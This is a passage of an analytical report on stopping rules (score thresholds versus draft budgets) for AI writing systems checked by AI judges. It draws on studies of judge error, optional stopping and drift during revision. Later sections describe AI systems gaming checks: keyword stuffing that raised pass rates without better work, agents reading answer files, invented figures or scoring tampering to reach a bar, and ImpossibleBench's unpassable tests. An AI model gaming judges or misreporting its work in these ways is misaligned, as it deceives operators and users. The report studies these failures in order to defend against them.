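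An operator could avoid nearly all exploits by taking the first draft, but quality also matters. Suppose again that exploits outscore everything and have no value, while honest quality follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. If drafts were free, the best budget would be 45 drafts, for an average quality of 3.5. With more drafts, exploits are selected too often, and at 200 drafts the average falls to 2.2. The best bar is about 3.9, which takes 41 drafts on average and delivers an average quality of 3.9. At these settings, both rules deliver an exploit in about 20 percent of runs. The threshold rule therefore keeps its advantage when the operator knows the task well enough to set the bar.

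The bar loses this advantage quickly when the task is harder than expected. If honest drafts have a mean of only 0.5 and the operator leaves both settings alone, the bar yields an exploit in 93 percent of runs and an average quality of 0.3. Best-of-45 still delivers an average of 1.8, and its exploit rate is unchanged because it still uses 45 drafts.

### What an extreme score is evidence of

Exploits are a crude model of error because each draft is either scored correctly or wildly overrated. Gui and colleagues also studied judges whose error varies from draft to draft. In their basic model, the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and true quality lies within fixed limits.

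An extremely high score could come from a good draft with a large error or from a bad draft with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The next table shows the chance that a draft with a given score is good, for a generator whose drafts are equally likely to be worth 1 (good) or 0 (bad).

| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | In the limit |
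|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good drafts and 2 for bad | 67% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 0% |

With Gaussian error (the bell curve), a bad draft needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good draft needs an error of only 9. An error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a draft that scores 10 is almost certainly good. A higher score is always better evidence of quality, but the share of bad deliveries falls slowly, and Gui and colleagues calculate that it shrinks more slowly than any power of $N$.

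A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a normal distribution, and in its tails the probability of an error falls by the same factor with each extra unit of size. Above 1, a higher score therefore gives no further information, and best-of-N levels off.

The Student-t distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its tail probabilities shrink more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, so a score of 100 is evidence of a huge error but almost no evidence of the draft's quality. As the budget grows, best-of-N first improves and then falls back toward the quality of a random draft. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails and a smaller best budget. With equal numbers of good and bad drafts, Gui and colleagues found that the best budget is 5 drafts with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and 22 to 24 with 5. The overall size of the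 errors had little effect on these numbers.

In the last row of the table, errors are no longer independent of quality, because the judge is less reliable on bad drafts. This might happen if it can check a plain summary but not a muddled one. Gaussian error was harmless in the first row, but here the highest scores go almost entirely to bad drafts, because only their errors are large enough to produce such scores. Strong selection then does worse than delivering a random draft.

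These limits apply to both rules, because raising the bar (shrinking $q$) and increasing the budget (growing $N$) both put all the weight at the very top of $Q$. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results directly for the threshold rule, which they describe as a possible model of "a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions". They allow true quality to have no upper limit. When errors are independent of quality, they show that raising the bar eventually delivers drafts no better than the generator's average if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, but improves quality without limit if the errors' tail is lighter than an exponential.

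Kwa and colleagues also show why an unbiased judge with light-tailed errors isn't enough. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge makes errors only on ordinary drafts, those between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every draft that scores above a high bar is then an ordinary one with a large positive error. As the bar rises, average quality tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because the better ordinary drafts need slightly smaller errors to clear it. The example still supports their point, since no bar can raise the average far above 1, however good the best drafts are.

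The shape of $Q$ also determines where a decline begins. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the quality of the draft best-of-N picks changes direction no more often than $Q$ does, so if $Q$ never falls, more drafts never hurt. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues had argued in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that this quality changes direction at most once, which holds if $Q$ has a single peak. For a threshold rule, raising the bar slightly helps as long as drafts right at the bar are worse than the average draft above it.

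A flaw that affects only the top 0.1 percent of scores can change at most 1 percent of best-of-10's deliveries, because a batch of ten rarely includes a draft that scores that high. With 3,000 drafts per batch, it can change 95 percent of deliveries. For the same reason, good results up to some number of drafts don't rule out a rare heavy-tailed error in the judge that ruins best-of-N at larger numbers. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of drafts can show that a larger budget is safe.

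### How often selection backfires

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem in 2022. Human ratings of true quality were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

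As selection grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain over a single draft closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. They chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Larger generators gained less from selection, but the peak came at about the same divergence.

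Under the formula, the gain peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which it disappears. For example, if a judge's benefit had vanished at 60,000 drafts, where the divergence is about 10, the best budget would have been about 32 drafts. The longest runs therefore went far beyond the useful range, and a decline at tens of thousands of drafts matters little to an operator who writes twenty.

The decline rules out the simplest model of error, in which the small model's score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would then have to keep rising. Heavy tails would explain a fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two open reward models. For instance, the scores that one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that errors depend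 on quality, as in the last row of the table above. However, they tested different reward models from Gao and colleagues, so heavy tails in the earlier experiment remain possible.

A newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and $K$ is the divergence allowed. For best-of-N, $K$ is close to $\log N$. Under this formula, performance levels off as drafts are added rather than falling, and more training data for the judge raises the number of drafts at which it levels off.

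Gui and colleagues tested their theory on simulated and real drafts. In the simulations, they used up to 512 drafts and varied the tail of the errors and the correlation between score and true quality. When quality was spread evenly between fixed limits, best-of-N never clearly declined with Gaussian or Laplace errors, but it declined at every correlation with the four heaviest-tailed distributions. A higher correlation only made the decline later and smaller. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best budget from 12 drafts to 32. When errors were largest for bad drafts, best-of-N declined in four of six settings, and in the worst one it fell below random choice. In another of the four, the judge had a *rank accuracy* of 83 percent, meaning that it usually put the better of two drafts first, so a judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong about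 the drafts it scores highest.

In a test on real mathematics drafts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each problem in two standard sets, MATH-500 and GSM8K, 256 times, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no decline in accuracy was distinguishable from chance. When they saw only the answer, there was one clear decline in eight tests. It occurred with a reward model called Tulu on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at 4 drafts and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The missing question can't be the whole explanation, because the decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format.

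The broadest test used PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, making 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt with the average of all 32. The difference is what a threshold rule would gain over a random draft if its threshold always accepted the top eighth. The gain was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

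| Judge on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top eighth against a random draft | Best number of drafts | Loss at 32 drafts against the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

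The gains and losses are in percentage points of correct programs. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For the last four judges, the operator would have done best to deliver the first program without scoring it. A bar and a budget both fail in these cases because high-scoring programs are worse than average.

Serious failures were therefore rare, and an ordinary accuracy test would have caught them, because all six judges ranked programs about as well as a coin toss or worse. Rank accuracy was nearly as good as the special measure of the top scores at predicting where cutting the budget would help. The incorrect programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to include a docstring, a short description of what a function does. The results also depended on which model wrote the code.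 Eurus's top choices were better than average among programs by Llama 3 8B and worse than average among those by Claude 3 Haiku.

These results are reassuring about small budgets with reasonably accurate judges, but they provide little evidence about rare exploits. If one draft in 200 is an exploit, only 15 percent of batches of 32 contain any. The language models and most of the judges in the dataset date from 2024, and a stronger generator may make different mistakes.

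### A bar with a slope

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically why best-of-N suffers when $N$ is too large. They compare it with an ideal system that delivers excellent drafts, and bound how much worse it can be. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the judge's average squared error on the generator's drafts. The *coverage* $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes the drafts that the ideal system would deliver. If the ideal system picks evenly from the best 1 percent of drafts, $C$ is 100.

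The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an excellent draft. The second term grows. Best-of-N makes no draft more than $N$ times as likely to be delivered, so the average squared error among delivered drafts is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.05 could become 0.4 after best-of-64, and after best-of-400 the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error. The same argument for a threshold rule gives $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/q}$, so a high bar magnifies errors as much as a large budget does.

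This is a worst case, in which the judge's errors are concentrated on the drafts that score highest. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist, which is consistent with the finding that real ones are uncommon. But they also observed a decline in practice when they tested best-of-N on GSM8K with a reward model called OASST. Accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell.

Their diagnosis is that $N$ does two jobs. It has to be large enough to find good drafts and small enough to limit the damage from errors, and no value may do both well. Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the two jobs:

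1. Write and score $N$ drafts, and use the scores to calculate a cutoff $\lambda$.
2. Write new drafts one at a time. Reject any that score below $\lambda$. Accept the others with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at $\lambda$ to 1 at the highest possible score.
3. Deliver the first accepted draft. If $N$ drafts go by without one, write one more and deliver it whatever its score.

This is a capped threshold rule with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. The cutoff, $\lambda$, is the value at which the average of $(\text{score} - \lambda)^+$ over the first $N$ drafts equals $\beta$, a second setting that controls how cautious the system is. Because $\lambda$ comes from the generator's own scores on the task, it falls when the task is hard, so the system doesn't search through hundreds of drafts for a score that only an exploit can reach.

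This is Weitzman's formula for the best bar, with $\beta$ in place of the cost of a draft. An operator who distrusts the judge therefore sets the cutoff as if each draft cost more than it does. For any fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that quality stays above a guaranteed level however large $N$ becomes, and accuracy on GSM8K did not decline as $N$ grew. With the right $\beta$, the guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor. That value is hard to find because it depends on the judge's error and the generator's coverage, and the operator usually knows neither.

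## Revising a draft against the same judge

Most writing and design agents don't write twenty separate drafts. They write one, read the judge's comments and revise it, so each version depends on the scores and comments before it. The simplest loop has three steps:

1. The judge reads the current version and returns a score and written comments.
2. The generator reads the version, the score and the comments, and writes a new version.
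3. The new version becomes the current one, and the loop returns to step 1.

A threshold rule ends the loop after step 1, once a version scores high enough. A budget rule ends it after a fixed number of rounds, and the system delivers the highest-scoring version it has saved.

Revision can make better use of a budget than independent drafts. Best-of-N uses the scores only at the end, so its last draft is no better on average than its first. Yu, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, describe a method in which the generator's prompt includes every earlier draft that scored above a set threshold, so later drafts can build on them. After N drafts, the method delivers the highest-scoring one. They prove that, under their assumptions, it needs fewer drafts than best-of-N to find a near-optimal answer.

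Revision can produce large gains when the judge is accurate. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test of algorithm engineering, four language models refined their programs for four hours and received a measured result after every attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points, on a scale where the best of the four averaged 1,520.

Best-of-N limits how much likelier a harmful draft can become, but that limit doesn't apply to revision, which changes what the generator writes. A generator that invents a figure in one first draft out of 10,000 might do so routinely after five rounds of comments asking for more concrete outcomes.

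A loop can therefore go wrong because the judge has many chances to misjudge nearly the same text, or because the text gradually changes to suit the judge.

### Judging nearly the same text again

Suppose a grant summary deserves a 7, the bar is 8, and the judge's scores for it vary from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The summary will then score 8 or more in 5 percent of readings. If the revisions change nothing important and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in $n$ readings is

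$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The summary's chance of passing at least once is 40 percent in 10 readings and 64 percent in 20. Without a cap on readings, it is certain to pass eventually, after 20 readings on average.

Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*. An experimenter who tests for an effect after every batch of data, and stops at the first significant result, will find effects that don't exist. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* that, with a 5 percent significance level and no real effect, the chance of a false positive is about 19 percent within 10 tests and 25 percent within 20. These figures are lower than the loop's because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. A loop that averaged all the scores of an unchanged draft would behave similarly, but an ordinary threshold rule ignores the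 earlier failures. Some statistical tests remain valid under continuous checking, but a fixed threshold does not.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors change from one reading to the next. If the judge always overrates or underrates the same text by the same amount, another reading gives the same score. Real judges' errors seem to be partly fixed and partly variable. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had the language model Qwen3.6-35B review 984 research papers repeatedly, with no edits between reviews. At the last repetition, 27 percent of the papers scored higher than in their first review and 28 percent scored lower.

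Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness, doesn't fully solve this. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converts an image of a table into HTML, judges the result and revises it. At temperature zero, three scores for the same input were identical only 69 percent of the time. About 54 percent of revisions left the previous output unchanged, so many of the later scores were for outputs the model had already judged.

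Under a budget rule, the same noise makes the winning score too high. If twenty versions of the summary all deserve a 7, the highest score averages about 8.1, and the system delivers the version whose score the noise raised most. The highest score reaches 8 in the same 64 percent of runs in which the threshold rule gives a false pass. If the versions are equally good, the committee loses only an accurate estimate of the summary's quality. A false pass under the threshold rule can do more harm, because it ends a run that might still have produced a better summary.

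### How much luck inflates the winner

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation for prompts rather than essays. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if the model answered more test questions correctly with it than with the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection.

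With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on the 600 questions, but with 256 the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The instructions often improved, but sometimes the apparent progress was entirely luck. On the bank queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the 600 questions did not rise.

Keeping only the edits that look like improvements can still make a draft worse. Suppose every edit lowers true quality by 0.6, and the error in comparing two versions also has a standard deviation of 0.6. About one edit in six will look like an improvement, and those edits will appear to raise quality by 0.3 on average, though each has lowered it by 0.6. Harmful edits were common in these experiments. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

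Because the loops reused the same test questions, a lucky version also kept its high score. Later versions had to beat that score, which may have protected the instructions from some harmful edits but could also have blocked real improvements. Similarly, in a writing loop that saves scores, if the fourth version of a summary gets an undeserved 8.6, a better fifth version that scores 8.4 will lose to it.

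### Drift toward what the judge likes

Noise in a judge's scores raises some and lowers others, but the judge's written comments push every revision in the same direction, which may not be the one the user wants.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays for college applications. One language model played both author and judge, with separate instructions for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and wrote comments, and the author revised it. The researchers ran every essay under four settings, in which the author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. This produced 92 series of essays each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

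They also hired 23 human raters, who had humanities degrees or taught the humanities. Three of them scored each version against the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from one series. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the raters did. In the last round, the raters' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. On everything else, improvement stopped after one revision or later reversed.

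For example, in one published run, a student's essay describes learning to lead a choral speaking team and ends with a joke about the team's success. The judge asked for deeper reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The author model added two stock sentences after the joke, stating that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership and influenced their style, and the judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the author model returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so these drops were noise.

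The gap between judge and raters was clearest when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But when they had GPT-3.5 score the essays without the earlier conversation, the scores stayed close to the human ones. Shared blind spots alone would have inflated those scores too, so the conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation.

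GPT-4's scores were also higher than the raters', but the gap was smaller and the raters' scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence of its size in current systems.

### Evidence from newer models

Hatzel and colleagues ran the closest test with a 2026 model, using Qwen3.6-35B as both editor and reviewer for ten rounds. When the instructions allowed only superficial edits, 36 percent of the papers ended with a higher score and 22 percent with a lower one. Scores also rose for 27 percent of the unedited papers, so the editing had a real but small effect. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, of which 42 percent rose and 19 percent fell.

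Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not raise scores further. It seldom did, and its changes to the methods may have introduced inconsistencies that the reviewer detected. Without human ratings of the edited papers, it's impossible to tell whether the superficial edits made the papers clearer or only fit the reviewer's preferences better.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a clearer case of drift, from a company's systems for reviewing contracts and code. One model rewrote the instructions for an agent that flags problem clauses, rather than revising individual drafts, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model found that explanations containing certain keywords were more likely to pass, so it instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations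 rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

The size of that jump is uncertain. The suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single number of cases that small can give both 23.1 and 80.0 percent, so the number of scored cases must have changed, unless the figures combine several suites. Another result from Wahi came instead from agents opening files that contained the answers. They scored 100 percent on a suite of 47 contract cases, against 68.1 percent in a sealed environment.

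The same loops also amplified mistakes in the answer key. A software error had labeled some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses, so the judge counted the agent's correct warnings as false alarms. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The faulty key would only have produced a few wrong marks if it had been used once, but the loop used those marks to revise the agent's instructions and made the agent worse.

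Training against a judge can cause similar drift. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers the model approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no measurable change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no such inflation.

Revision can make a draft worse even without the judge's comments. On one of the two datasets that Kim used, the average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over eight versions of each table. On 99 of those tables, the decline was just as large when the generator received only a general instruction to improve instead of the judge's comments. The generator tended to rewrite correct structures in its usual style, for example by turning a label in one cell into a header across the whole table. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*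 (2026) found a similar weakness on a subjective rating task, where every language model did worse on a second attempt but humans did better.

### How long the drift lasts

To compare how the two stopping rules affect drift, suppose the first few revisions of a summary improve it, while later ones mostly raise the judge's score without making the summary better.

| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
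|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| True quality | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

A bar of 8 ends the run after three revisions, when the summary is at its best. Raising the bar only slightly, to 8.5, extends the run to seven revisions and lowers the summary's true quality to 6.6. A bar slightly above any score the summary can reach is worse still, because the system keeps revising and true quality keeps falling. Raising a budget from three revisions to eight lowers the delivered quality from 7.3 to 6.4, because the judge gives its highest score to the version that has drifted furthest.

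On a harder application, where every score and quality is half a point lower, reaching the bar of 8 again takes seven revisions, and the delivered quality is 6.1. Stopping after three revisions would have delivered 6.8. As with independent drafts, a fixed bar makes the run longest on the tasks where extra rounds do the most harm.

Repeated attempts can also get almost everything to meet a fixed standard. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulated conference with language-model reviewers, authors revised rejected papers and resubmitted them. Average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by language models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every paper written by a language model. Some of the rise probably didn't come from the revisions, because some of the rejected papers had been underrated by chance the first time.

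No experiment seems to have run revision loops under both rules and asked people to rate the results. Kim comes closest, by applying several rules to the same saved versions of each table and comparing the versions they selected with the correct table. One, a threshold rule, stopped at the first version in which the judge found no errors. Another, a budget rule, chose the highest-scoring of eight versions. The table below shows the average change in similarity to the correct table, in percentage points, compared with delivering the first version.

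| Delivered version | FinTabNet (financial tables) | OmniDocBench (mixed documents) |
|---|---|---|
| First with no reported errors | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Last | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Best in hindsight | +1.9 | +2.6 |

On the financial tables, the threshold rule's result lies between those of the two versions of the budget rule, so this comparison doesn't favor either rule. Tie-breaking mattered more. Around 80 percent of the judge's scores were 95 or higher out of 100, so ties were common, and on the financial tables later versions were usually worse. Delivering the earliest tied version is a sensible default because it avoids unnecessary drift. Better versions existed on both datasets, but the judge mostly failed to identify them.

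### Keeping the final judgment fresh

The simplest remedy for repeated judging is to score each version once and keep that score. A program can detect an unchanged version and skip resubmitting it. This doesn't help if the generator changes only a comma, so the operator may also want to reduce the noise in each score.

Averaging a fixed number of readings per version makes false passes less likely. With four readings, the standard deviation in the example falls from about 0.6 to 0.3, and the chance of a false pass falls from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent. Over twenty versions, the chance of at least one false pass falls from 64 percent to about 1 percent. The operator has to choose the number of readings in advance, because adding readings only until the average passes would make false passes more likely again. Averaging does not remove a preference that the judge shows in every reading.

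A fresh final judge addresses both noise and drift. It sees only the final version and gives a verdict without comments. If it has the same 5 percent chance of a false pass and its errors are independent, the chance that the summary wrongly passes falls from 64 percent with the loop's judge alone to 3.2 percent with both. Under a budget rule, its score for the winner is also unaffected by the luck that made that version win. But if the final judge sends comments back to the generator, it becomes part of the loop, and later versions can drift toward its preferences too.

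The final judge doesn't have to be a different model. The GPT-3.5 judge without the conversation history tracked the human raters well, although a judge from another model family may be safer where the generator and judge share a bias. But when Kim had judges from two other model families choose among saved versions of the financial tables, their choices were worse on average than the first version. It's therefore worth keeping the first draft as a candidate and having the final judge check whether the revisions improved it.

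A fresh judgment may correct the reported score without improving the delivered result. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. They also tried choosing a rewrite on half of the test questions and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this gave no better results than keeping every apparent improvement.

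Requiring a clear margin before replacing a draft may reduce the damage from unnecessary edits. One rule in the table experiment replaced the current version only when a new one scored at least 20 points higher. This rule gained 1.2 percentage points on the mixed documents. On the financial tables, it changed only 12 of 476 outputs and avoided nearly all of the decline. However, Kim chose the margin after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

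The remaining remedy is to give the generator and the judge separate contexts. The generator can benefit from seeing earlier drafts and comments, but the judge usually needs only the task, the rubric and the current version. Wahi applied a stricter form, restarting the diagnosing, rewriting and reviewing models in every iteration with no earlier conversation. Within an iteration, though, the rewriting model kept the reviewer's objections for up to three attempts at a change. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just be more likely to satisfy that reviewer.

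## Cheating by a system that knows the rule

Without intending to, a generator can happen on an exploit or let its drafts drift toward a judge's taste. A capable agent may also know what will end its task and plan for it. Suppose the charity tells the writing system that it will accept the first grant summary that scores 8, and the latest draft has scored 7.7. If the system has worked out that the judge never checks figures, inventing one percentage would raise the score to 8.

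### What each rule rewards

The strength of that temptation depends on the rule. In a simple model, any passing score is worth 1 to the system under the threshold rule, and any failing score is worth 0. Under the budget rule, each point of the final score is worth 1. Inflating a score by $x$ points subtracts $x^2$ from the system's total, because a larger lie takes more effort and the operator is more likely to notice it.

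With a bar of 8, a draft that deserves a score of $s$ needs $8-s$ extra points to pass. The system gains by adding them only if $(8-s)^2$ is less than 1, which means the draft must deserve more than 7. With a budget, the system's net gain from adding $x$ points is $x - x^2$, which is largest at half a point, whatever score the draft deserves.

| Honest score | Inflation under a bar of 8 | Net gain | Inflation under a budget | Net gain |
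|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8.5 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a bar of 8, a system has the most reason to cheat when its work falls just short, because a tiny lie earns the full reward. Above 8, neither cheating nor honest improvement adds to the reward, so a system that prefers to avoid work has no reason to fix the remaining faults in a summary that has passed. With a budget, every added point increases the reward. A system whose draft deserves 8.5 has as much reason to inflate the score as one whose draft deserves 6.5, and it still has that reason after each honest improvement.

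The assumption that larger lies have a greater downside for the system fits invented figures but not tampering with the scoring program, where the downside is about the same whether the system then records an 8 or a 10. When tampering, a system working to a bar has as much incentive to cheat on a draft that deserves 3 as on one that deserves 7.9, and a system working to a budget has every reason to record the highest possible score.

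A system that falls short of the bar could also keep working honestly. In the earlier example with drafts at 0.05 each, an honest pass cost an average of 1 when one draft in 20 passed, and 20 when one in 400 did. Suppose a pass is worth 5 to the system and cheating costs 3. On the easier task, honest work costs less than cheating. On the harder one, it costs more than a pass is worth, so the system gains 2 by cheating and nothing by giving up. The operator could remove this incentive to cheat by making an honest admission of failure worth more than 2. Under a budget rule, there is no level of difficulty at which honest work suddenly stops being worthwhile, because an honest system always has a draft to deliver.

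Cheating also leaves different evidence under the two rules. When a system only has to reach a passing score, such as 8.0, a cheated score can look like any other pass. An operator who collects independent drafts on many tasks might still notice far more scores of 8.0 than of 7.9, which honest drafts would be unlikely to produce. Under a budget, the most effective cheat often produces an extreme score, and a 9.9 is suspicious from a generator that seldom scores above 8.5. A system that expects this suspicion may aim for a lower score when it cheats.

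All of this describes an agent that values what the rule rewards, but a language model receives no reward for scoring 8. Its behavior depends on what its training rewarded. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and therefore takes their cheating as evidence of what they learned in training.

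### People with a target

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested how a target affects people. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best and gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, the 90th percentile in an earlier trial. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The first two groups received a flat $10.

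Afterward the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their word lists and reports in separate sealed boxes, so they had good reason to think nobody could compare them, but the researchers could because each student had received a unique set of letters in the final round.

| Group | Overstated at least once | Overstated when exactly one word short |
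|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 14.8% (4 of 27 rounds) |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34.5% (10 of 29) |
| Goal of nine words, with pay | 30.2% | 48.5% (16 of 33) |

As in the model, students lied mostly when they had just missed the goal. Those who overstated their results in some rounds and admitted missing the goal in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the former and 5.0 in the latter. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was small enough to be chance, so a goal may be enough to tempt people to lie even without pay. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students should understate their results as often as they overstate them, and only the group without a goal did so.

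Most of the students never overstated anything. The paid group could have kept all the money, but only one student took a dollar for a round that he or she had reported as a miss. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people weigh the reward against the discomfort of lying, and that a one-word lie is easy to justify.

"Do your best" is not a budget rule, however. A budget rule rewards every point, but the group told to do its best earned the same $10 whatever it wrote. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a bar is added to work with no stakes.

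A later experiment comes closer. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (2010), Cadsby, Song and Tapon again used a word game, comparing pay for reaching a target with pay for each word and with a tournament for bonuses, which rewards the highest scores somewhat as best-of-N does. People produced about as many words under all three schemes, but they cheated significantly more with a target, whether the researchers counted false words, rounds with false claims or people who made a false claim. According to EHS Today's *Study*, a trade-press report on the experiment, people cheated more often the closer they were to the target.

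These results contradict the simple model, in which everyone inflates a little under a budget. The model leaves out the discomfort of telling any lie. If every lie carries a fixed penalty of 0.3 on top of $x^2$, cheating under the budget never produces a net gain, because the most it could gain before was 0.25. With the bar, cheating is still worthwhile for drafts that deserve between about 7.2 and 8. When there is a target, the whole reward depends on the last word needed to reach it, so one lie earns much more than it would at a few cents per word.

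The human evidence is also less settled than the first experiment suggests. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a study of 159 undergraduates in which high goals again led more people to cheat. But Keith (2018) repeated an American experiment of this type with 101 participants and did not find the expected effects. Chao and Larkin's *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, revised June 2026) says researchers still know little about which parts of a goal system lead people to cheat.

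### Tests that no honest program can pass

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from tests that they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established collections and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one. The researchers instructed the models being tested to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty. A model whose program passes has therefore broken the instructions.

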